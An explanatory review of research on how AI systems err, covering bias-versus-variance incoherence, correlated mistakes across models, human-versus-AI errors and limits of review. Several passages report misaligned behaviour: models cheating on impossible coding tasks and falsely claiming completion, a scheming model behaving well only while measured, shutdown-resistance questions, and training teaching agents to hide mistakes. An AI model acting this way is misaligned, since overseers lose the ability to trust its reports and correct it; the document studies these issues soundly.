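Hägele and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, investigated whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. In summer 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tests included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a broad range of subjects), coding tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as whether they would resist being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance in those answers reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

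Multiple-choice answers aren't numbers, so the researchers treated each answer as a list of probabilities. If A is the correct option out of four, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always picks B has bias but no variance. A model that picks A and B equally often averages (½, ½, 0, 0), which gives a squared bias of ½, a variance of ½ and an incoherence of 0.5. Guessing evenly among all four options also gives an incoherence of 0.5 on this measure, not 1. The main results use a related measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and the researchers report the same pattern with both.

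For coding, they ran each SWE-bench task 30 times and recorded whether the agent's program passed each test. If it passes a test in a share q of the runs, then

bias² = (1 − q)², variance = q(1 − q), incoherence = q

because the two parts add up to 1 − q. So for a single test, incoherence is simply the pass rate. Added up over many tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass on another attempt.

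Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every task and model. Among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones but much more incoherent. Telling models to reason for longer improved their accuracy, and it slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent. Incoherence can rise even as a model improves. If a model's squared bias falls from 100 to 25 and its variance from 100 to 50, its error drops from 200 to 75, but its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

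The clearest case came from small models that researchers trained to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models had less systematic error (bias) and less random error (variance), but bias fell much faster, so they learned the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence". In everyday use, an incoherent agent has muddled aims or keeps undoing its own work. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, and a model that almost never errs can be highly incoherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model and replied that the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors. The team revised its blog post to say so explicitly.

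Separate evidence indicates that the everyday meaning covers more than one property. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) analysed about 9,000 coding runs by six older agents and compared which features of each run, such as its length or its share of errors, led a statistical model to predict success. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, an agent using the largest Llama model scored 0.35 across repeated attempts at one task but only 0.07 across different tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on both. The gap between the two agents may come partly from the software around them, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the raw features. Still, an agent can evidently repeat itself on one task without having a stable approach to others. The "Hot Mess" experiments measured only repetition on the same task.

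The paper's conclusion about safety was also contentious. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Critics asked why variance should reassure anyone about a powerful system. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a wrong goal is less dangerous if it changes from run to run, and that a scheming model would show up as bias because it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. The second reply works only if the model schemes during the test. If it behaves well while researchers are measuring it, they will record its ordinary mistakes and learn nothing about what it does later. (Nor does bias imply bad intent, since a model that always misreads the same date is consistently wrong too.)

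Critics also said the paper overstated the effect of size. Sohl-Dickstein answered that more intelligent systems were more incoherent in two of the three settings. But one of those was a survey in which people ranked animals, AI models, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence and by how consistently they pursue their goals. It recorded opinions about everyday coherence, so it can't show how variance changes with size. The other was the experiment with small trained models. For real language models, the revised post fairly describes the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent.

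Another objection was that reasoning length may only be a proxy for difficulty. One version holds that the result is trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. That doesn't follow, since a model can also give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time. For a single coding test, a lower pass rate means *lower* incoherence.

A more careful objection accepts the comparison within each question but doubts that longer reasoning causes the scatter. On some questions, a short argument can justify only one option, while a longer argument can lead to several. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whatever model was answering. A model may also reason for longer when it is already unsure. Sohl-Dickstein called the link with length extremely robust, which supports the pattern's existence but doesn't explain it. To show that longer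 reasoning causes the scatter, researchers would have to control its length. When Hägele and colleagues did this with the models' own settings, incoherence mostly went down slightly.

The last criticism is that a single number combines several mechanisms. An agent may have lost track of something it read earlier, may never have looked for a fact it needed, or may have had all the facts and weighed them badly. One critic proposed telling these apart by repeating the relevant information just before the decision, and then by giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. Any failures that remained after both changes would come from weighing the facts badly. The critic expected lost information to explain most of the incoherence in long runs but hadn't run the test. This objection still stands, and the authors say they haven't investigated the mechanisms.

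### Scatter in newer agents

More recent studies mostly record whether repeated attempts succeed, without separating random from systematic error. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent, based on the model GLM-5.1, five times on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so an evaluator who compared only the totals would have thought the agent very consistent.

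In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, the figure would be 75% (1 − 0.5³ − 0.5³), so most outcomes were much more consistent than a coin toss. Gemini had mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra had them on only eight. A low count doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good, because it could be failing the other tasks every time.

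Runs with identical scores can also fail in different ways. On one expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. The paper suggests that Doubao has a fixed fault, which is plausible, but its three runs could also have gone wrong in three different places.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared the routes agents took across three attempts at the same task. How closely agents followed the usual successful route varied less when they failed every attempt than when their results were mixed. The paper takes this as a sign of two kinds of failure, one from lack of ability and one from unreliability. However, the difference is small. Agents followed nearly the same route every time in 25.4% of the cases where they always failed and 23.1% of those with mixed results.

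### Do false premises repeat and slips scatter?

A fixed false belief can produce bias, and an occasional slip in reasoning can produce variance, though this pairing may not always hold. If the notes of the shop's agent wrongly say "delivery takes 4 days", it will reorder at 80 units in every run. If it occasionally gets 20 × 14 wrong, it might order 208 units in one run and 280 in the next nine.

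This is a conjecture, because Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers varied but didn't record whether each error came from a false premise, a faulty inference or poor judgement.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors on factual questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's standard answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. This agrees with the "Hot Mess" result that larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. Tan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text. If so, many of these errors would be fixed false beliefs.

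False premises can also produce random errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for the same person's birthday, apparently because it had no fixed date stored. Faulty reasoning, in turn, can be systematic. A model that has learned to subtract any number in a word problem will subtract the number of small kiwis every time, even though their size doesn't affect the total.

The same kind of false belief can also recur across runs with different consequences. In the vending machine experiments, two agents held false beliefs about a delivery, and one closed its business while the other recovered. An evaluator looking at final balances would see different results, although the runs went wrong for much the same reason.

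Poor judgement can be systematic too. *Memphis* (2026) tested one of OpenAI's Sol models on several fixed versions of a simulated job that involved finding lights and stands. In all three rounds, the agent stopped looking for lights in one version and improvised stands in another. In an earlier simulator with different code and different simulated workers, 14 of 16 audited trials failed because of improvised stands. So the agent repeatedly gave up searching too early, and a second attempt would probably have ended the same way.

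Results may vary between runs even when the model reasons well. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes three sources of variation: randomness in the model's output and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between attempts. A shop agent told to "keep enough stock" might order for two weeks in one run and four in the next, with sound reasoning both times. The model's settings also affect variation. If the software always selects the most likely next word, a model may repeat an error that would otherwise appear in only some runs.

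An evaluator could use Li and colleagues' probes to test the conjecture directly. The evaluator would freeze one situation, give 30 fresh copies of the model each probe and the choice of action, and check whether the wrong actions vary less when the copies have misread a fact.

### When repeated attempts help

Averaging k independent answers divides the variance by k and leaves the bias unchanged. With 25 answers, the mean squared error falls from 100 to 4 for the model that answers 90 or 110, and from 200 to 104 for the one that answers 100 or 120. The model that always answers 110 doesn't improve. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 sets of probabilities from o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell about as much as the formula predicts.

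Voting works differently because it picks the most common answer. The model that says 90 or 110 would never reach 100 by voting. On a question with two options, the result of the vote depends on how often a single attempt is right.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 79% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

So voting helps with scattered errors only if the correct answer is the most common one. Otherwise it makes the result worse.

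*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on agents that looked up documents to answer 200 questions, running each question ten times. The table compares a single attempt, a majority vote of three attempts, and a rule that the agent answers only if all three attempts agree. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One attempt | Majority of three | All three agree | Questions answered under that rule |
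|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting raised scores by at most two points. Mehta argues that this is because agents' errors are systematic, since an early wrong action commits the agent to a bad route. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where it took at most two different routes in ten runs. For Llama, which gained most from voting, the share was 25%. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because about 30% of the repeated "errors" on the hardest questions were correct answers in different wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

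Requiring agreement between runs worked much better for three of the four models, but it left around 40% of questions unanswered and meant running everything three times. Disagreement between runs also predicted wrong answers better than the model's stated confidence, which was close to useless.

Repeated attempts help more when something outside the model can recognise a good one. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent using GPT-4 solved 17.94% of a set of coding tasks in one attempt. With six attempts, at least one passed the tests on 32.67% of the tasks. That is a large gain, but if every attempt had an independent 17.94% chance of success on every task, the figure would have been about 69% (1 − 0.8206⁶). It was lower because the agent failed many of the tasks nearly every time. As with Scout's choices among attempts, the gain depends on being able to discard the failures.

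Asking a model the same question again doesn't reveal a self-consistent error, because the model repeats the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested a common detection method that flags questions on which a model's answers vary. It detected inconsistent errors well, but did about as well as chance, or worse, on self-consistent ones. Checking answers with a different model may help, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

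## How AI errors differ from human errors

Asking a person or a second model to check an answer helps only if the checker doesn't make the same mistake. People also overlook false premises, reason badly and choose poorly. Several studies have given people and language models the same questions to see whether they make the same errors. These studies cover premises and inference fairly well, although many of the models tested are old. They hardly cover judgement over long tasks.

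### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" and so accept the question's false premise, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) tried 50 new questions of this kind, including one about where whales have their gills. People gave the sort of answer the question invited 64% of the time. Some of them may believe that whales have gills, which would be ignorance rather than an illusion. Asking separately whether whales have gills would tell the two apart, much as Li and colleagues' probes do for agents.

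In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on an early version of ChatGPT. One question asked which comic strip features Snoopy, but called him a cat instead of a dog. ChatGPT reported 13% of such errors, and 17% when the wrong word was further in meaning from the right one, such as "mouse". People also notice these more distant errors more readily. But the difference for ChatGPT was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed questions that earlier papers had used as examples. Vicuna, a smaller open model, reported about 2% of each kind of error.

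ChatGPT missed more than 80% of the errors despite instructions to report them. Newer models do better on some tests of false premises, but a fair comparison with people would have to use the same trivia questions.

People and models may also differ in why they answer flawed questions. The usual explanation of the Moses illusion is that people don't notice the error. DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction in the yarn problem but answered anyway. Some people may also notice the error in the Moses question and answer anyway, out of politeness or because they can tell what the questioner meant, but an experiment that records only their answers can't show this.

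### When content interferes with logic

People tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion, a habit known as belief bias. For example, the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that cats are flowers. Belief bias is a content effect, in which the subject of a problem changes how well someone reasons about it.

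Earlier researchers compared people and models on syllogisms. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, instead tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday situations. One question asked whether soup on the table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. Both people and models often got this wrong, though they did very well when the soup was on the stove. Both also tended to be wrong about what happens when Ali sits in a wagon and pushes on it.

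People averaged 71%. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose errors best matched theirs, scored 61%, and its results across question categories had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, but their responses were less like people's. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors well, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and some defended them.

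Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar pattern with puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs $0.20, but the tempting answer is $0.40.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

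The smallest models mostly gave other wrong answers, such as "a lot". As models improved, they first fell for the trap more often than people do, then largely stopped. So in both studies, models of middling ability made the most human-like errors. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that makes few mistakes has few to compare with people's.

The resemblance also weakens an argument by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who concluded from models' failures on reworded questions that models don't genuinely reason. Earlier work by Lupyan found that people who can state the rule for even numbers still sometimes call 798 odd, and few would conclude that these people can't reason. Studdiford and Lupyan also suggest that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns. They have only behavioural evidence for people, but their evidence for models is direct, because changing the activity of content-sensitive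 neurons had a larger effect on how closely models matched people than changing neurons that track a problem's structure.

Models don't share every human weakness. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on sentences that sound acceptable until the reader thinks about them, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have". None of the models consistently made the same errors as people, but they didn't judge the sentences reliably either.

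### Few matched tests of judgement

People often expect their own projects to take less time than similar projects did in the past, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. They also keep spending on a failing plan because of what they have already put into it.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents NeurIPS questions to work on, and the agents sometimes dropped ideas after small tests and finished with time to spare. But one agent also kept its negative conclusion despite repeated criticism, which looks like ordinary human stubbornness.

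This comparison uses a general description of people, because that study had no human baseline and the one in Vending-Bench comes from a single person. A matched experiment would give people and agents the same plan, budget and sequence of bad news, ask both how long they expected to need, and record when they changed course. Until someone runs one on tasks like these, we can only guess whether agents are slower or quicker than people to change course.

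### Measuring whether two systems fail together

Two systems can make the same kind of mistake but make it on different questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that earlier researchers designed for comparing image-recognition systems with people. It treats two systems as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong, and allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

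kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the systems have accuracies a and b and their errors are independent, then

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose two systems are each 90% accurate and agree on 94 items out of 100.

| | System B right | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System A right | 87 | 3 |
| System A wrong | 3 | 7 |

The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. The systems both fail on seven items, when they would both fail on only about one if their errors were independent.

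Raw agreement can't show whether two systems share errors more often than chance predicts, because accurate systems agree most of the time anyway. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. If two systems agree on 82% of items, their kappa is 0 when both are 90% accurate and 0.64 when both are 50% accurate.

A weakness of this measure is that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore created a version that counts only matching answers and uses the probability a model gives to each option. If the questions above have four options and both systems are certain of every answer, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813. If the systems choose the same wrong option on four of their seven shared failures, the observed agreement is 0.87 + 0.04 = 0.91, and the new kappa is about 0.52.

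### Different models, the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied their measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

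| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

However, two students who both miss a question would probably also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time, the rate expected from random choice, because test writers include wrong options that look right. Without human answers to the same questions, the 60% figure doesn't show that models are more alike than people. Kim and colleagues do cite a separate study of creative tasks in which models' responses were much more alike than people's.

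Mistakes in the answer key can also create agreement, and they matter more as models improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the source of HELM's questions, have errors in their answers. Suppose two systems answer all of those questions correctly and the key marks them wrong. If each also fails independently on another 3.5% of questions, they both score 90% and their kappa is about 0.63, although they share almost no real mistakes. This can't explain all the overlap, because many of the models in these studies made far more errors than that, but it could explain some of the rise in similarity among the best ones.

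*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 problems wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of those problems, every model chose the same wrong answer. The answer key for such a question may be wrong, so a person should check it before concluding that the models share a blind spot.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Weaker models lower the vote's accuracy, but most of the models' errors would have cancelled out if they had been independent.

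The same thing happens with agents' decisions. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 14 of the fast systems were competent, meaning they chose correctly more than half the time and could answer enough of the questions. All 14 answered every factual probe correctly and still chose the wrong action in the same 141 situations. If their errors had fallen at random within each type of situation, the expected number of such situations would have been zero. GPT-6.1, which reasons before choosing, chose correctly in 40% of the 141, compared with 88% of situations overall.

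The failures shared by all 14 systems are weaker evidence than they seem. Six of the systems are Qwen3.8-27B or models built from it, two come from a smaller Qwen model, and three are versions of Gemma 4, so shared origins probably explain part of the overlap. Some of the 141 "errors" may also be good actions missing from the answer key, a problem Li and colleagues found elsewhere in their data. Still, the hosted models Jev and OpenAI Decisions also failed in these situations, and a developer who used one of the 14 systems to check another would have caught none of these errors.

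Shared errors can affect people directly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have received no interviews. When each employer ranked them with a randomly chosen model, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since all the employers were filling the same job.

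### Are AI mistakes less predictable?

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in 2025 that AI mistakes are less predictable than human ones. People tend to make mistakes when they lack knowledge or are tired, so colleagues can guess when to double-check their work. A model may solve a difficult problem and then fail at a trivial one, sounding equally confident both times.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the difference is deeper. They say that models process pieces of text while people perceive situations, so models can make errors no person would, such as treating the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. However, their examples don't show how often such errors occur. Systems that work in very different ways can also make the same mistakes, as the soup and wagon questions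 show.

How predictable AI errors are depends on what someone uses to predict them. Judging by the Colombian law questions, one model's errors are a good guide to another's. Human errors predicted Gemma 4 12B's errors fairly well, but were a worse guide to those of stronger models. What people find difficult is sometimes a poor guide, since systems that could solve Olympiad problems still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Schneier and Sanders are right that this will surprise someone who assumes a model good at proofs must be good at counting, though it won't surprise a developer who has tested the model on counting.

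### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), considers a plan to have AI agents do much of the research into making AI systems safe. The paper argues that if developers train these agents on human approval, the errors that remain will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents are honest.

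Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught in review | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |

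Reviewers caught 74% of the errors before training but only 35% afterwards, so the remaining errors are harder to spot. But reviewers also missed fewer errors in total, 17 instead of 26. On these numbers, the work has become safer to rely on, as long as readers don't treat a clean review as proof that the work is correct.

Two things could reverse this. Agents can produce far more work than people, and reviewers would miss 34 errors if the agent produced twice as much. Training could also make the agent better at hiding mistakes instead of avoiding them. If training turned 20 of the obvious errors into subtle ones, reviewers would miss another 18.

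Bowkis and colleagues don't have an experiment that shows which effect is larger. They point out that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These failures are serious, but evaluators caught them, so they provide little evidence about errors that nobody catches. A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent, one on reviewers' approval and the other on correct answers that the reviewers can't see, and count the errors that reviewers miss in each one's work. The answers could come from finished research projects whose results the agent hasn't seen, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest using for related experiments.

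AI systems may also make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones and which reviewers may therefore overlook. For example, an agent might put the purpose of a secret test in a file name that the model being tested can read. But an unfamiliar mistake can be easy to see. If a model left the small kiwis out of a count of kiwis, most adults would spot the error.

The concern about correlated errors in research has better support. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly declaring a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, that chance is at least 10%.

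Replacing human reviewers with a model introduces the same problem. If one of the two 90% accurate systems that gave the same wrong answer to four questions graded the other, it would approve four of the other's ten wrong answers and reject three right answers to questions it had got wrong itself. It would therefore report 91% accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, the model judges jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5.

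Disagreement between judges is still useful. In the same study, when the judges disagreed about an answer, people also disagreed about whether it was right in 27% of cases, over eight times as often as when the judges agreed. A developer could therefore send the disputed answers to people first, though this wouldn't catch answers that all the judges wrongly accept.

### Making the comparison fair

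How people compare with AI systems depends heavily on the conditions, including the time allowed. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. A comparison at a single time limit would not have shown this reversal. Those agents are now old, so the balance has probably shifted.

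Comparisons of AI and human error rates also depend on the tools and expertise the people have. In one study, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and they weren't allowed to use a search engine or consult a colleague, though they would have done so at work. The system was good at these cases, but the study doesn't fairly estimate how often doctors get them wrong in practice.

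Researchers also have to decide whose performance to use as the human baseline. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, 62% of recorded human attempts succeeded, but nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. The baseline could therefore be 62%, which describes a typical attempt, or close to 100%, which describes what a group can do between them. It would be unfair to compare one attempt by a model with the group figure.

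People who answer without help can be hard to find. Hagendorff and colleagues excluded 45 of their 500 participants because they said they had used a language model or another outside source, and others may have done so without saying. Running one system repeatedly also isn't a substitute for testing many people. Cai and colleagues gave each question to ChatGPT 1,000 times, which measures how much one system's answers vary rather than how much people differ from one another.

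Comparing the causes of errors is harder still, because someone has to label them. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people labelled the same 179 items for a particular kind of reasoning failure and agreed fairly well (kappa 0.66), but their agreement with the study's original labels was below 0.1. The people found the failure in about 41% of the items, while one model used as a judge labelled only 13% as having it. If a study used people to label human errors and that model to label AI errors, it would show a large difference even if there was none.
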